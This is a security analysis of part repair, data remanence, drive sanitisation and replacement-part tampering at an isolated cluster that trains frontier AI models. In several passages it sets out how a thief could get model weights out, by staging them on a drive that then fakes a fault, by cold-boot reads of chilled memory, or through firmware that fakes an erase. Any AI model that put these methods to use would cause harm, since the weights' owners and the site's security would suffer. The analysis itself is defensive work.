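A firmware update might fix the drives without the need to replace them, but it could take a long time to arrive. Maneas and colleagues found that drives with early firmware versions could be replaced at ten times the rate of drives with later ones, yet 70% of drives stayed on the same version throughout the study. Gupta and colleagues report that vendors typically took around five months to fix firmware bugs in Meta's network cards, and 52 weeks in one case. At an isolated site, the update would then need a security review before installation.

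Even a bug in the operator's own firmware can overwhelm the repair system. A fault in the startup software of Meta's network card left some servers unable to boot over the network. Unplanned outages reached 9.11% of the servers with that card, which would be more than 1,100 servers in a cluster of 12,500. Meta's normal update system skipped any group of machines that had a server in repair, so it missed many of the servers that needed the fix, and recovery took six weeks.

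Replacement rates also depend on the hardware's age. In the NetApp fleet, they rose for the first 12 to 15 months and reached two to three times their later level. Lu and colleagues saw no such early peak in most of the NVMe models they studied. A new site can't know which pattern its drives will follow, so it should plan its spares and secure storage for an early peak.

### The two inputs with the largest effect

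The number of accelerator faults and the share that end in a replacement together have the largest effect on the estimate. With everything else at its central value, moving accelerators from their low case to their high case raises the total from 15 parts a day to 32, and the number of technicians from 19 to 66. The drive replacement rate has the next largest effect, raising the total from 17 parts a day to 30, but the number of technicians rises only from 29 to 40 because drives are quick to replace.

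## What data a removed part still holds

About 20 parts a day come out of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, and some of them keep data without power. The potential harm from losing a part depends on how much permanent memory it has and what the cluster's software, or an attacker, has written there. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, but almost any part has room for a password or an encryption key, which is only a few bytes long.

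### What manufacturers disclose

A manufacturer's statement of volatility, sometimes called a letter or certificate of volatility, lists each memory in a product and whether its contents survive a loss of power. According to NI's *Letters of Volatility*, owners need this information when a device leaves for repair or disposal. *We need letter of volatility (LOV) or statement of volatility (SOV)*, a request by anonymous123 on NVIDIA's forum, adds that the document generally covers what kind of data each memory stores and how to erase it.

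Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server from 2021, has almost 40 entries for memory that keeps its contents without power, but none for a GPU. Dell leaves out components that the buyer chooses and provides information on some of those separately.

No statement of volatility appears to be public for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs or DGX servers. NVIDIA supplies letters of volatility for its network cards and switches through support cases. In *MCX515A-CCAT Letter of Volatility*, Anthony asked why the letter for one network card was not public, since customers who bought through a reseller needed it. NVIDIA's support staff told Anthony only to open a case. Intel offers a letter for its network adapters on its public support site.

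Dell lists a statement of volatility, updated in April 2025, for its *PowerEdge XE9680L* server, which holds eight of the newer H200 or B200 GPUs. As the 2021 example shows, a server's statement doesn't necessarily cover its GPUs, so a buyer would have to check whether this one does.

A buyer of training servers could ask for a certificate like the one NVIDIA (2025) wrote for Jetson Thor, a small computer module for robots. It lists 128 gigabytes of working memory that clears when the power goes off, 64 megabytes of flash for startup software, and a 256-byte chip that identifies the module. It also gives the commands for erasing the flash and the chip.

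The document has to match the exact part number, because two cards with nearly the same name can contain different components. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* explains that during a chip shortage, the company sold some A100 cards without a separate security chip that other A100s carried.

Even a complete vendor statement describes only normal operation. Dell says that ordinary programs and the operating system can't write to the management controller's main flash because the controller's firmware protects it, but an attacker who has taken over that firmware could write anything that fits. Laudano (2025), in a letter for Broadcom, states that the permanent memory on the company's storage adapters holds no user data, but this also describes only normal operation.

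### The parts one by one

The sizes below come from Dell's statement for the 2021 server. Newer machines will differ, but they need most of the same components.

| Part | What it keeps without power | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Firmware, drivers and diagnostic software | 8 GB |
| RAID controller, which manages a group of drives | Data still waiting to go to the drives when the power failed | 8 GB |
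| Server board | Startup software | 32 MB |
| Built-in network port | Firmware | 8 MB |
| Front panel | Serial number and a copy of the event log | 4 MB |
| Power supply | Firmware and identification | 130 to 220 KB |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip | Encryption keys | 128 bytes |

**Accelerators.** A removed GPU loses the contents of its HBM but keeps its firmware, a record of memory repairs and some settings. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* lists settings for error correction, for links between GPUs and for confidential computing, a mode that protects data during processing. The GPU stores these settings in a small memory called the InfoROM. In normal use, none of the retained data includes model weights.

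Vendors nevertheless sell the right to keep a failed GPU on the grounds that it may hold data. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018) offered some customers the right to keep a whole sled of GPUs after an upgrade. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) extended the coverage to all components of a DGX A100, and NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) added the DGX H100. All three refer to sensitive data in "system memory" without naming a particular chip. Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) includes a similar offer, and Dell accepts no responsibility for data on parts that customers return. These documents show that buyers worry about data on GPUs, but they are weak evidence that a GPU keeps anything important, because a vendor has good reason to offer the service even if the risk is tiny.

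**Network cards.** An NVIDIA employee says in *Letter of Vloatility* that two older cards store their firmware in flash memory. Data-processing units such as the BlueField-3 also run their own operating system, which needs storage for files, logs and passwords, so a site should treat them as small servers.

**Management controllers** can hold administrator accounts, network addresses and event logs as well as firmware. Dell's front panel keeps a second copy of the event log, which remains if a technician wipes only the controller.

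**Switches.** The switch trays in NVIDIA's rack-scale systems run a Linux-based operating system. A switch's configuration can include addresses, administrator accounts and the layout of the network. An outsider with enough of this information could work out how the cluster is organised.

**Memory modules, transceivers and power supplies.** A memory module has a small chip that stores its specifications even without power, and a transceiver has one that stores its identity and calibration. Dell says the operating system can write to the power supply's firmware memory, although software protects it. These parts can't hold a useful amount of a large model's weights, but any writable field of 32 bytes can hold an encryption key.

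### What training leaves on local drives

Local drives hold by far the most data. Guo and Tomlinson describe them as one tier of a storage system that also includes shared file and object storage. Training software uses local drives mainly for speed. A server can save its piece of a checkpoint to a local drive within seconds, then copy it to shared storage while training continues. It can also cache training data locally to avoid fetching the same examples again.

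Old files often stay on the drive after the software has finished with them, because deleting a file usually just marks its space as free. Time in transit doesn't clear the drive either. Unpowered flash cells typically hold their data for several days to years, according to *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* (2018).

Anyone who reads the logs can learn a lot about the research, including the model's configuration, the software versions and the progress of the run. Startup drives often also contain credentials, such as the keys and certificates that a server uses to log in to shared storage. NVIDIA's DGX H100 has two mirrored 1.92-terabyte startup drives, so either one holds a full copy of the system's files.

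When a program fails, the operating system may save a copy of the program's memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to study. The dump can contain part of the model, a batch of training data, or a key that normally exists only in memory. With the right settings, NVIDIA's software also saves GPU memory. Servers that have just broken down are the most likely to hold a recent dump, and their parts are the next to leave the cluster.

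### How many drives hold the model

Suppose a model has two trillion parameters and stores each as a two-byte number:

2 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 4 TB.

Express Computer Systems' *Dell PowerEdge XE9680 Rack Server Chassis (16x E3.S EDSFF)* lists a maximum of 122.88 terabytes across 16 drives, or 7.68 terabytes each. One of these drives could hold all the weights. The 3.84-terabyte cache drives in NVIDIA's GB200 trays are each slightly too small, so a thief would need two.

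A checkpoint is much larger than the weights because it also contains the optimiser state, the extra numbers that the training software uses to decide how to change each weight. The common Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. Training software often stores each average in four bytes, along with a more precise four-byte copy of the weight itself:

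2 × 10¹² × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 28 TB.

The optimiser's running averages matter to a rival who wants to continue the training from the same point, but a thief can run the model without them. Some teams store the optimiser state in fewer bytes, which shrinks the checkpoint.

The number of drives a thief needs depends mostly on how the software divides the data. In the table's split layouts, each server is assumed to save its piece to a single drive. The layout with 12 copies is based on Meta's trial, in which 12 groups of GPUs each held a complete model.

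| Layout on 12,500 servers | Checkpoint data per server | Weights per server | Drives needed for all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone, saved whole | None | 4 TB | 1 large drive or 2 GB200 cache drives |
| 12 copies, each split across about 1,042 servers | 27 GB | 3.8 GB | 1,042, one for each piece |
| 1 copy, split across all servers | 2.2 GB | 0.32 GB | 12,500 |

A whole checkpoint would fill four of the large drives or eight of the cache drives. Shared storage also tends to spread big files over many drives, so a failed drive there would usually hold only fragments of them.

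Collecting the pieces from ordinary failures would take far too long. With 12 copies, 12,500 drives hold a piece of the model. At the central replacement rate of 0.98% a year, about 123 of them would leave the racks each year. As the collection grew, most new drives would duplicate pieces the thief already had. On average, a complete set would take

1,042 × (ln 1,042 + 0.58) ≈ 7,800 drives,

or about 64 years. The pieces would also come from different checkpoints, and training changes the weights at every step. That second obstacle disappears once training has finished and the servers store a fixed model.

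An attacker who controls a server could use malicious software to gather the weights over the training network and write them to one drive. At an illustrative five gigabytes a second, writing 4 terabytes would take about 13 minutes. The software could then make the drive report a fault, and a technician would routinely remove it. Splitting the checkpoints limits how much data can be recovered from a drive that really has failed, but it doesn't protect against this attack.

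The attacker could also compress the model by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, usually with some loss of quality. This would shrink the model from 4 terabytes to 1, small enough to fit on a single GB200 cache drive.

Smaller parts would carry data out more slowly. Moving 4 terabytes in management-controller flash would take at least 500 chips of 8 gigabytes each. At the central estimate of 0.7 server boards replaced a day, that would take about two years, or six months for the compressed model. The attacker would have to control the firmware of every controller involved and leave enough space on each chip for the controller to keep working. The plan is unlikely, though not too slow for the attacker described in the SL5 draft.

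### How long memory lasts after power-off

HBM and server memory take seconds or longer to lose their data after power is removed, although Dell says volatile components lose it immediately. Both are forms of dynamic memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the system has to refresh it many times a second. When the power goes off, refreshing stops and the charges gradually drain.

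Attackers can use that delay in a cold-boot attack. They cut the power, quickly restart the machine with their own software or move the memory to another machine, and copy what remains. *Lest We Remember*, the study that made the attack widely known, found that DRAM keeps its contents for several seconds at room temperature, even off the motherboard. Cooling preserves the data for longer. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites the same research as showing that a chip cooled to −50 °C with a can of compressed air kept 99.9% of its data for minutes. Princeton CITP, the research centre behind *Lest We Remember*, says that data can survive for minutes or hours if the chips stay cold.

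Newer memory still has this weakness. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) covers DDR4 and DDR5, the types used in recent computers. For most modules at room temperature, useful data was unlikely to survive beyond about ten seconds, though some modules held it longer. Kicksecure's *Cold Boot Attack Defense* gives the range in those tests as a split second to several minutes. 3mdeb tested modules without the error correction that server memory normally has, but the memory cells work in the same way.

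Published power-off tests don't seem to include HBM. The closest evidence is in *ColumnDisturb* (2025). The researchers stopped refreshing HBM2, an older generation, for one, two and four seconds with the power on, and some bits flipped. They expect HBM2 to share the behaviour they measured in DDR4 because the underlying memory array is the same.

Heat makes the data disappear faster. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) equates a retention time of 3 seconds at 45 °C with 246 milliseconds at 85 °C. If the change is exponential, retention time halves with every

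40 °C / log₂(3 / 0.246) ≈ 11 °C

of warming. Extending the same curve to −50 °C turns the 3 seconds into about 19 minutes. That is well outside the range of the data, but it fits the cold-boot results. An accelerator is hot when it fails, so its memory should lose data especially quickly at first.

Memory contents hardly matter in a normal repair. Replacing an accelerator takes about four hours by the earlier estimate, and blowing the coolant out of a tray alone takes five minutes. After an hour without power at room temperature, a part has been off for 360 times the ten seconds that 3mdeb gives for most modules.

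The exception is an insider who, within seconds, pulls a warm memory module, chills it and reads it nearby. Holding the 4-terabyte model would take 63 modules of 64 gigabytes each, so stealing the weights this way would be conspicuous. HBM is denser. Dell's *PowerEdge XE series* lists 288 gigabytes per GPU for one recent generation, so 14 GPUs could hold the model. But HBM is fixed to the GPU package, so the thief would have to restart the whole GPU in another machine before the data faded.

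An encryption key is a more realistic target because it fits in one module and can be recovered even if some of its bits have decayed. *On recovering block cipher secret keys in the cold boot attack setting* (2022) explains that most decaying bits settle into predictable states. An attacker who knows those states can narrow down the possible keys and test them.

Some equipment is designed to save the contents of its memory when the power fails. The RAID controller in Dell's 2021 server copies its cache to flash so that data not yet written to the drives isn't lost. Cutting power to the card therefore preserves the data, and waiting an hour won't clear it.

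### Secrets that need only a few bytes

Even the 128-byte security chip in Dell's list could hold four 256-bit keys, and NVIDIA treats the equivalent chip in the DGX H100 as a separate replaceable part. A site that sends out 20 parts a day would send out about 7,300 a year, and nearly all of them could hold a key.

How useful a stolen secret is depends on its purpose. A password for the training network is of little use to someone outside an isolated site unless they also have help from an insider or have tampered with a new part during delivery.

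A drive-encryption key is worse because it can expose data that has already left the site. Suppose a site returns an encrypted drive, and months later the key leaves in the memory of a power supply. Anyone who kept the drive or a copy of its contents can then use the key to read the data. If the site returns a complete compute tray with its drives still inside, the key and the encrypted data may leave together.

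The site can change a lost password to limit the damage, and it can stop trusting a certificate or a returned device. It has no similar remedy once someone else has the weights, or has an encrypted copy and the key leaks.

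## Clearing, destroying or keeping parts before they leave

An isolated site can erase a removed part, destroy it or keep it. For drives, which can hold a whole model, the choice depends largely on decisions the site made before the failure. If a drive has always encrypted its contents and the key is stored elsewhere, the site can make the data unreadable by destroying the key, even after the drive stops working. The site has to destroy or lock up a failed drive that was never encrypted.

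### What the standards require

The main US guideline is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) revised for the first time since 2014. It defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Someone selling an old laptop might need to protect against a few hours' work with recovery software. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with a state's resources, so a method that satisfies an ordinary auditor may be too weak.

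The guideline has three grades of sanitisation. Clearing uses the drive's ordinary write commands. Purging aims to prevent data recovery in a laboratory but can leave the drive usable, while destroying makes it permanently unusable. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, warns that clearing can leave data exposed on modern drives, so clearing is a poor choice for an isolated site.

The 2025 revision contains less practical instruction than the old one. NIST kept its guidance on cryptographic erase, but for other techniques it now refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an industry standard for erasing storage), US National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or a standard approved by the reader's own organisation.

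SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, requires designated staff to explicitly approve the removal of equipment for off-site repair, and requires the organisation to sanitise it first (control MA-2, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *MA-02 Controlled Maintenance*). Control MP-6 requires sanitisation before disposal, release or reuse, with a method strong enough for the data (Open Security Architecture's *MP-06 Media Sanitization*). PE-16 requires the site to authorise components that enter or leave and to keep records of them.

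According to grokify's *MA*, a copy of the maintenance chapter, a useful repair record lists the escort and the components removed. myctrl.tools' *SR-11(2) Component Authenticity* requires the organisation to keep parts under configuration control while they await repair or return to service. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SR-12 Component Disposal* notes that disposal can happen during maintenance as well as at the end of a system's life, and that even shipping documents can reveal information.

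Under the catalogue, the site decides who approves a removal and which erasure method to use. At 20 parts a day, MA-2 could require up to 7,300 approvals a year. An approver who signs them all without checking adds little security, so the site needs fixed rules for each type of part and a quick way to refuse any part that doesn't meet them.

The March 2026 SL5 draft omits the maintenance (MA) and media-protection (MP) chapters, as well as PE-16 and SR-12. The omission doesn't exempt a site from these controls. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. They plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's level for secret information in the cloud. That level includes SR-12, according to myctrl.tools' *SR-12 Component Disposal*, but sets no particular method of disposal.

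An update on 4 June 2026 doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Thiergart and colleagues now count 43 controls in ten families, the same number of families as in March. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* still uses the March section numbers, which leave no room for a new chapter. The Task Force's *Open Questions* doesn't cover repairs, returns or the disposal of storage media. A site that follows the draft would have to write its own rules for all of these.

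### Encryption from the first write

Many data-centre drives can encrypt everything they store. The drive's controller encrypts each block of data with a media key on its way to the flash chips, and decrypts it on the way back. This gives no protection on its own, because the drive will decrypt the data for anyone who switches it on. The owner also has to lock the drive with a second key. The drive then stores

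encrypted data = E(media key, data)

encrypted key = E(unlock key, media key)

where E(k, x) means x encrypted with key k. Without the unlock key, nobody should be able to recover the media key, and without the media key the data is unreadable.

At an isolated site, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Before first use, a technician commands the drive to create a new media key, so that a key from the factory is no longer in use.
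2. The site locks the drive with its own unlock key, which it stores on a key server inside the boundary.
3. At each startup, the server that contains the drive fetches the unlock key and holds it only in memory.
4. When the drive comes out for good, the site deletes the unlock key and records the deletion.

The site has to turn on software encryption before it stores any data. Flash drives put new data in fresh cells and erase the old cells later. If a site turns it on after a month of use, unencrypted copies from that month may still be on the chips.

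Encryption fails if the attacker has the key. A compromised server has the unlock key for its own drives and could hide a copy in another part. Faulty or malicious drive firmware could also leave an unprotected copy of the media key on the drive.

A second layer of encryption, in the server's software, helps protect against bad drive firmware, because an attacker who controls the firmware but not the server gets only data that the software has already encrypted. The SL5 draft applies the same principle to network links between sites, requiring two encryption devices in series from different suppliers. Neither the drive's encryption nor the software's stops an attacker who controls the server and can smuggle out its keys.

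### Erasing a drive that still works

Cryptographic erase is the fastest method. The technician sends a command, and the drive destroys its media key and creates a new one. The old data becomes unreadable within seconds, regardless of the drive's size.

The method fails if a copy of the old key survives, if the drive generated a key that an attacker can guess, or if some of the data was never encrypted. A technician can't easily tell whether it worked, because reading the drive gives meaningless data after a successful erase and would give the same result if the drive still held a hidden copy of the old key.

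Overwriting doesn't rely on keys, but it works badly on flash. A drive contains more flash than the user can access, because it needs spare cells to spread wear and replace blocks that fail. A drive sold as 3.84 terabytes might contain 4.40 terabytes of flash. If a technician filled every address with zeros, about 0.56 terabytes of cells could still hold old data, enough for more than half of the 1-terabyte compressed model described earlier. Overwriting is also slow. At an illustrative 3 gigabytes a second, one pass would take about 21 minutes.

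Many drives have a sanitise command that erases all their flash, including the spare cells. It is much better than overwriting, but the drive's own firmware carries it out and reports the result. An attacker who had replaced the firmware could make the drive report success without erasing anything. NIST added guidance in 2025 on how far to trust a vendor's version of these techniques, though firmware tampering by a state is a harder problem than a vendor's mistake.

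Using both methods takes little extra effort. The site can run a cryptographic erase followed by a full flash erase, then delete the unlock key from its own server. That way, a mistake in one step doesn't expose the data.

### When the drive no longer responds

A failed drive may not accept any command, including one to erase its data. If the fault is in the controller or the power circuit, the data on the flash chips can still be intact. A thief could then have a laboratory repair the fault, or remove the chips and read them directly.

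Whether the thief gets anything useful then depends on the location of the key.

| Location of the key | What the site can do | What a thief needs besides the drive |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Destroy or keep the drive | A way to read the chips |
| On the drive, with no lock | Destroy or keep the drive | A repaired controller |
| On the drive, locked with a key from the site's key server | Delete the unlock key | A copy of the unlock key, or a flaw in the lock |
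| In a security chip in the same server | Clear or keep the security chip | The security chip |
| Only on the site's key server | Delete the key | A copy of the key |
| Only in the server's working memory | Switch the server off | A copy made before the power went off |

The first two rows describe the dangerous setups. If a drive encrypts its data but has no lock, an inventory may list it as "encrypted" even though anyone who repairs it can read the data. Keeping the key in the server's security chip is safe enough if only the drive leaves, but not if the vendor takes back the whole tray.

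If a drive's encryption key is stored on the site's own server, the site can cryptographically erase the drive by destroying the key, even if the drive is dead or a firmware bug has left it read-only. NIST's 2025 revision clarifies when an organisation may rely on externally managed keys like this.

The key server needs backups, however, because losing its keys would mean losing the data on every drive. A key that a technician deletes today may survive in last night's backup, so the deletion isn't complete until the site removes the key from the backup too.

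If a local drive holds only copies of data in shared storage, the server could encrypt it with a random key generated at startup and kept only in memory. After a power cut, the old data would be unreadable and the server would start again with an empty drive. Reloading the cache would take time, but there would be no stored key to back up, delete or steal later. The site would have to prevent crash dumps from writing the key to another drive.

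Technicians also can't check whether a dead drive was locked, so the site should record the lock state of every drive at each startup. If the record for a dead drive is missing, they should treat the drive as unencrypted.

### Destroying parts on site

Destruction doesn't depend on the drive's firmware or encryption keys, but it has to reach the memory chips. A drive can have many chips, on both sides of its circuit board, so a hole drilled through the case may miss some. The disposal company All Green Recycling points out that degaussing, which wipes magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, doesn't erase flash memory. It recommends destroying any drive if the owner can't verify a purge.

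The NSA's rules for classified storage call for grinding solid-state drives into particles of about 2 millimetres. A shredder that cuts metal into strips a few centimetres wide could leave a memory chip intact.

The workload is small. If two people spend 15 minutes on each drive, 4.2 drives a day take about two person-hours. At an illustrative 150 grams a drive, a year's drives would produce about 230 kilograms of grit. The site should own its grinder and keep it inside the boundary, so that only the grit leaves. After a bad batch, when technicians might pull more than 200 drives a day, the extra drives can wait in a locked store.

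Destroying accelerators makes less sense, because their HBM is empty by the time they reach the store and the data left on them is mostly firmware. The site can rewrite the firmware chip with an external programmer and compare its contents with a known good copy, if the vendor allows it and supplies the copy. The accelerator's own update command would be less reliable, because compromised firmware could fake the update.

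Some data in an accelerator is permanent by design. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to have an identity key that the manufacturer embeds in the chip, for instance with fuses. The site can't change that key, so when it returns an accelerator, it should also remove it from the list of trusted hardware. Otherwise someone could repair the accelerator, alter it and try to bring it back in as one the site still trusts.

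Network cards, switches and server boards vary more. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume in their July 2025 draft that an organisation knows where its information is, and they warn that one that doesn't will probably lose control of some of its media. If the vendor won't supply a complete list of a board's memories, the site can't know that it has erased them all, so it should destroy the board or keep it.

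### Contracts for keeping failed parts

Some customers can pay an extra fee to keep a failed part without paying list price for its replacement. NVIDIA sells one such service that covers only the solid-state drives in its DGX servers, and a comprehensive one for DGX servers and network switches.

The comprehensive service appears to include accelerators, because NVIDIA's 2020 datasheet covers all of a system's components. *NVIDIA DGX Systems Support*, a page from the reseller Scan, describes the same coverage and lists the newer DGX B200. A separate NVIDIA datasheet says only that customers may "retain products during an RMA action". None of these descriptions makes clear what happens when one GPU fails in a tray of four, so a buyer should get the word "accelerator" into the contract.

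A site that waits until its first sensitive part fails may no longer be able to buy the retention service. In 2018, NVIDIA sold the comprehensive service only with a new machine or when the machine's support contract was renewed. Under the 2020 datasheet, each distributor decides whether to offer retention, and the customer must have an active support contract.

These offers cover NVIDIA's own systems. An operator that uses another company's servers needs the same right from that company. Dell, for example, has a programme that lets customers keep GPUs.

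Public prices for drive retention are rare. Aztek Computers' *718-DG7074+P2INR31*, a retail listing, offers it for a DGX H200 at $4,938. Covering 12,500 servers at that price would cost about $62 million. At Alibaba's average failure rate, about 1,225 of the roughly 125,000 drives in those servers would need replacing each year. The fee would be about $50,000 per drive kept if it covered one year, or $10,000 if it covered five. A customer of this size would surely negotiate a lower price. Even so, paying for a new drive whenever it keeps an old one may be cheaper than buying the service.

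### What it costs never to return an accelerator

Keeping accelerators costs far more than keeping drives. As a share of the cluster's purchase price, the yearly cost is

r × k × s

where r is the share of accelerators that fail and need replacing each year, k is the number of accelerators the site gives up for each failure, and s is the accelerators' share of the cluster's price.

The central estimate is seven accelerator replacements a day, or about 2.6% of the accelerators a year. If accelerators make up 60% of the cluster's price and technicians can replace them individually, keeping the removed ones would cost about 1.5% of the cluster's price each year. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, the cluster would cost $5 billion and the kept accelerators about $77 million a year. A different accelerator price would change the dollar figures but not the percentage, as long as the 60% share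 stayed the same.

The table repeats the calculation for the low and high replacement estimates and for larger units.

| What the site keeps after one failure | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| A tray of four | 2.1% | 6.1% | 17% |
| A baseboard of eight | 4.2% | 12% | 34% |

These figures are for a site that pays full price for every replacement. A retention contract should reduce the cost, and so would salvaging working parts from the trays. Once the warranty expires, the site has to buy replacements anyway, so keeping the old parts costs almost nothing extra.

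For comparison, a site that kept all of its roughly 1,500 failed drives a year would spend about $1.5 million replacing them, or 0.03% of the cluster's price, assuming $1,000 per drive. Drives are also the parts most likely to hold the model. A site with a limited budget should therefore keep or destroy every failed drive, and keep failed accelerators only if it has reason to think their firmware memory holds something sensitive.

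Parts that stay on site still need guarding. At the central estimate, a site that kept every data-bearing part, including accelerators and network cards, would have about 23,500 after five years. They would probably all have to leave when the site closed, unless the owner had already destroyed them.

### Proof and custody

A certificate of erasure normally identifies the drive and the method. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* lists the model, serial number and sanitisation method among the certificate's contents, and distinguishes verification from validation. Broadly, verification means checking that the erasure finished on a particular drive, while validation means deciding whether the result is good enough to trust.

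For validation, a laboratory inside the site could take apart a sample of erased drives and read the chips directly. If it found no data on 300 randomly chosen drives, the site could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%:

3 / 300 = 1%.

But 1% of 1,500 drives is 15 a year. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one drive a year slips through, the laboratory would need about 4,600 clean results, or three years' worth of failed drives. Sampling can expose a broken procedure but can't justify releasing drives that might hold the weights.

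The site also has to show that the drive it destroyed is the one that came out of the rack. Inventory software can read a drive's serial number electronically while the drive still works, and link it to a server and slot. Technicians then scan the drive when they remove it, when it enters the locked store and when it reaches the grinder. Every day, someone who didn't handle the parts checks that

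parts removed = parts in store + parts destroyed + parts returned

with all four totals counted from the start of operations. The check has to compare serial numbers as well as totals. An insider could put a worthless drive into the grinder and walk out with the real one, and the totals would still agree.

A dead drive can't report its electronic serial number, so the technician has only the printed label, which an insider can move to another drive. The site could photograph each drive when it arrives and put its own numbered seal across the case, so that switching drives would at least require a convincing forgery.

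Scanning mistakes will cause false alarms. A site that handles 20 parts a day and scans each one four times would make about 29,000 scans a year. An error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 29 mismatches a year, few enough to investigate properly. A rate of one in 100 would produce about 290, and staff would soon start to assume that every mismatch was a typing error.

Large cloud companies also combine erasure and destruction. Google says it overwrites retired drives, checks the result, and crushes or shreds any it can't erase. Microsoft also says it destroys drives it can't wipe. Amazon says it keeps devices that stored customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't include the number of drives that go missing.

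### How Morgan Stanley lost its drives

According to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2022), the wealth-management business of the US bank Morgan Stanley repeatedly hired a moving and storage company to decommission thousands of drives and servers. The company had no experience of destroying data, and Morgan Stanley failed to monitor its work properly. The failures went back to 2015 and exposed the personal information of about 15 million customers.

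Tech Newsday's *Morgan Stanley agrees to pay $35 million fine for data security lapses* (2022) reports that Morgan Stanley's moving company received 53 storage arrays containing about 1,000 drives. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would replace that many drives in about eight months. Fortune (2022) reports that the movers sold thousands of the bank's devices, and buyers later found them in an online auction with the data still on them. The devices had encryption software, but nobody had switched it on.

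Morgan Stanley agreed to pay the SEC $35 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, had already fined its banks $60 million in 2020, and a group of states obtained another $6.5 million in 2023. Sophos, a security company, quotes the SEC's findings that Morgan Stanley bought back 14 more unwiped drives in June 2021, holding at least 140,000 pieces of customer information, and that most of the drives from the 2016 decommissioning were still missing.

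Morgan Stanley would have found the losses early if it had reconciled serial numbers. Instead, it learned of them in 2017, a year after the decommissioning, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of its hardware emailed the bank. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a drive from an isolated training site would have no reason to tell the operator.

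## Checking replacement parts before they are installed

A cluster that loses about 20 parts a day needs about 20 new ones. Each delivery gives an attacker another chance to plant an altered part. Suppose an attacker sends one altered part a month and the site's checks catch 95% of them. The chance that at least one gets through within a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

This assumes that staff treat each altered part they catch as an ordinary faulty part and ask the vendor for another. If they recognised the first one as an attack and closed off that route, the attacker would get one try, with a 5% chance of success. Better inspection doesn't make up for failing to investigate. Even if the checks caught 99% of altered parts, an attacker with 12 tries would still have an 11% chance of success.

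IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, lists tampering with hardware before installation among the threats that the industry neglects. The warning covers cables, cooling and power equipment as well as computer parts, so a site needs to check all of them.

### Why spares are harder to trust than the first delivery

The original hardware arrives in bulk, usually before any valuable weights are on site. The owner can send guards with the trucks, compare thousands of supposedly identical parts with one another, and spend weeks testing them.

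An urgent spare travels alone, often by ordinary courier, with the site's address on the box. Anyone who intercepts it knows which customer will receive it and can guess that a server there is broken. The outage also puts staff under pressure to skip checks. Very fast delivery leaves less time for tampering in transit, but the part may have been in a local warehouse for months before it was ordered.

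Refurbished parts have already been in another customer's machine and on a repair bench. Scratches, fresh solder and a replaced label may come from a legitimate repair, so an inspector can't treat them as evidence of tampering. A site under NVIDIA's standard DGX terms would have to negotiate to get only new parts.

If someone altered the design or the production line, every part in a bulk delivery would have the same flaw, so comparing the parts with each other would not reveal it.

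### Known cases and a disputed one

In the best-known case of interception, staff at the US National Security Agency diverted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the repackaged equipment on to the customers, according to an internal document from 2010 that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. One of the document's photographs shows a Cisco carton, and Cisco later said that it shipped some equipment to decoy addresses to protect sensitive customers.

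Counterfeiters usually want to make money. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, who ran companies in Florida and New Jersey, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment. His suppliers in China and Hong Kong had modified older or cheaper devices to look like new, expensive ones, and some of these devices ended up in US military systems. In 2025 the German technology publication Heise reported that dealers had sold used Seagate hard drives as new. Someone had reset the drives' standard usage counters, but a second log still showed thousands of hours of operation.

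Bloomberg Businessweek claimed in 2018 that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and other companies. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Bloomberg stood by its reporting. Such an attack may be possible, but the report is poor evidence that one has happened.

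### What the standards require

The March 2026 SL5 draft adopts several supply-chain controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and adds guidance.

| Control | What NIST requires | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| SR-3(3) | Pass security requirements on to subcontractors | Look further up the chain, at suppliers' own suppliers |
| SR-5(2) | Assess components before accepting them | Test a sample of accelerators |
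| SR-9 | Run a tamper-protection programme | Protect every part of the accelerator that handles unencrypted data |
| SR-10 | Inspect components for tampering | Inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards |
| SR-11 | Keep counterfeits out and report any found | Buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers |

Under SR-5(2), Thiergart and colleagues want the site to confirm that the server can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator refuses unsigned firmware. Testing a sample makes sense when 100,000 accelerators arrive at once. It is a weak check for spares, because a site that tested one in ten would miss a single altered accelerator nine times out of ten. The site has about seven replacement accelerators a day to check, so it can test them all.

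The draft also calls for using several suppliers where feasible. This is realistic for drives and memory modules but much harder for accelerators, because a cluster built around one company's chips can't use another's.

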